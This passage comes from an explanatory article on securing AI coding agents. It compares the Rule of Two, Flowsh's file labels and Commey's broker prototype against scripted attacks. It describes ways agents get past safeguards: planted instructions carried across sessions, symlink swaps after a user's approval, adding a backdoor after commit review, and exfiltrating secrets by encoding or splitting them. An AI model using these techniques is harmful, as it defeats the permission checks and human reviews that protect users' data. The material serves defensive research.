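The third property includes changing things, so the rule also covers some of the sabotage that the lethal trifecta leaves out. But it applies to a whole session rather than to individual actions. An agent that reads the stranger's issue, checks private logs and edits the refund code has all three properties, even if nothing from the logs reaches the public. Nine of the 17 workplace tasks in Kim and colleagues' test combined all three. The Rule of Two would require supervision for every run of those tasks, whereas Flowsh completed a few without supervision and required it only for particular actions in the rest.

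Dividing work into sessions can also hide a risk. One session might read the issue and save a summary, and the next might read that summary with access to private data. Each session could appear to satisfy the rule, but the summary may still contain the stranger's instructions. A team using the rule should treat such files as untrusted input. Flowsh does this automatically with its saved labels.

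### Permissions for files instead of names

Labels and permissions protect a file only if the software can identify which file an action will affect. Suppose a policy protects `.env`, where the shop keeps its passwords, and the agent tries to read `config.txt`. If `config.txt` is a symbolic link to `.env`, a check based on the name would let the agent read `.env`. Flowsh avoids this by attaching labels to the file system's record of a file, which stays the same whatever name a command uses.

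*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, October 2026) proposed making this a general rule, under which a system authorises the actual object an action will use and then uses only that object. Many earlier attacks worked because a system broke this rule, as Codex did when it judged a Git command by its name. Lists of forbidden commands have the same weakness. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which between 69% and 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the kind.

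Commey's prototype runs the agent in a sandbox that can't open project files directly. The agent sends each request to a broker, which follows any links to find the real file, applies the policy to it and checks again when opening it. Programs that the broker starts run in a sandbox built from the same policy.

A user's approval also covers the real file. An earlier version of the prototype recorded only the request, so an agent could get approval to read a harmless certificate through a link and then point the link at the password file. In the corrected version, the approval no longer matches if the link changes. It also works only once and expires after ten minutes. For a Git commit, the approval covers the staged content as well, so the agent can't add a backdoor after the review.

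Commey tested the prototype with 74 scripted attacks. A list of permitted tools let 66 succeed, and adding a typical command sandbox reduced this to 56. The prototype let 2 succeed and held 14 for a person to review. It added about four milliseconds to a simple request. It completed only four of seven development workflows, and couldn't create a virtual environment or run a build that started other programs. Many real projects need one or the other, so the prototype isn't yet a practical replacement for an ordinary sandbox.

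The two successful attacks sent a secret to a permitted address. One encoded the secret, and the other split it in two. The broker had identified the file and the destination correctly, but it didn't track what the agent had read. Commey writes that stopping this requires either information-flow tracking or never giving one agent both the secret and a way to send it out. Flowsh's labels could supply the tracking, but no one has tested the two designs together. Rashidi surveyed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare sandboxes and permission systems on the same attacks, so the low attack counts for CapScope, Flowsh and Commey's prototype don't show which of them protects best.
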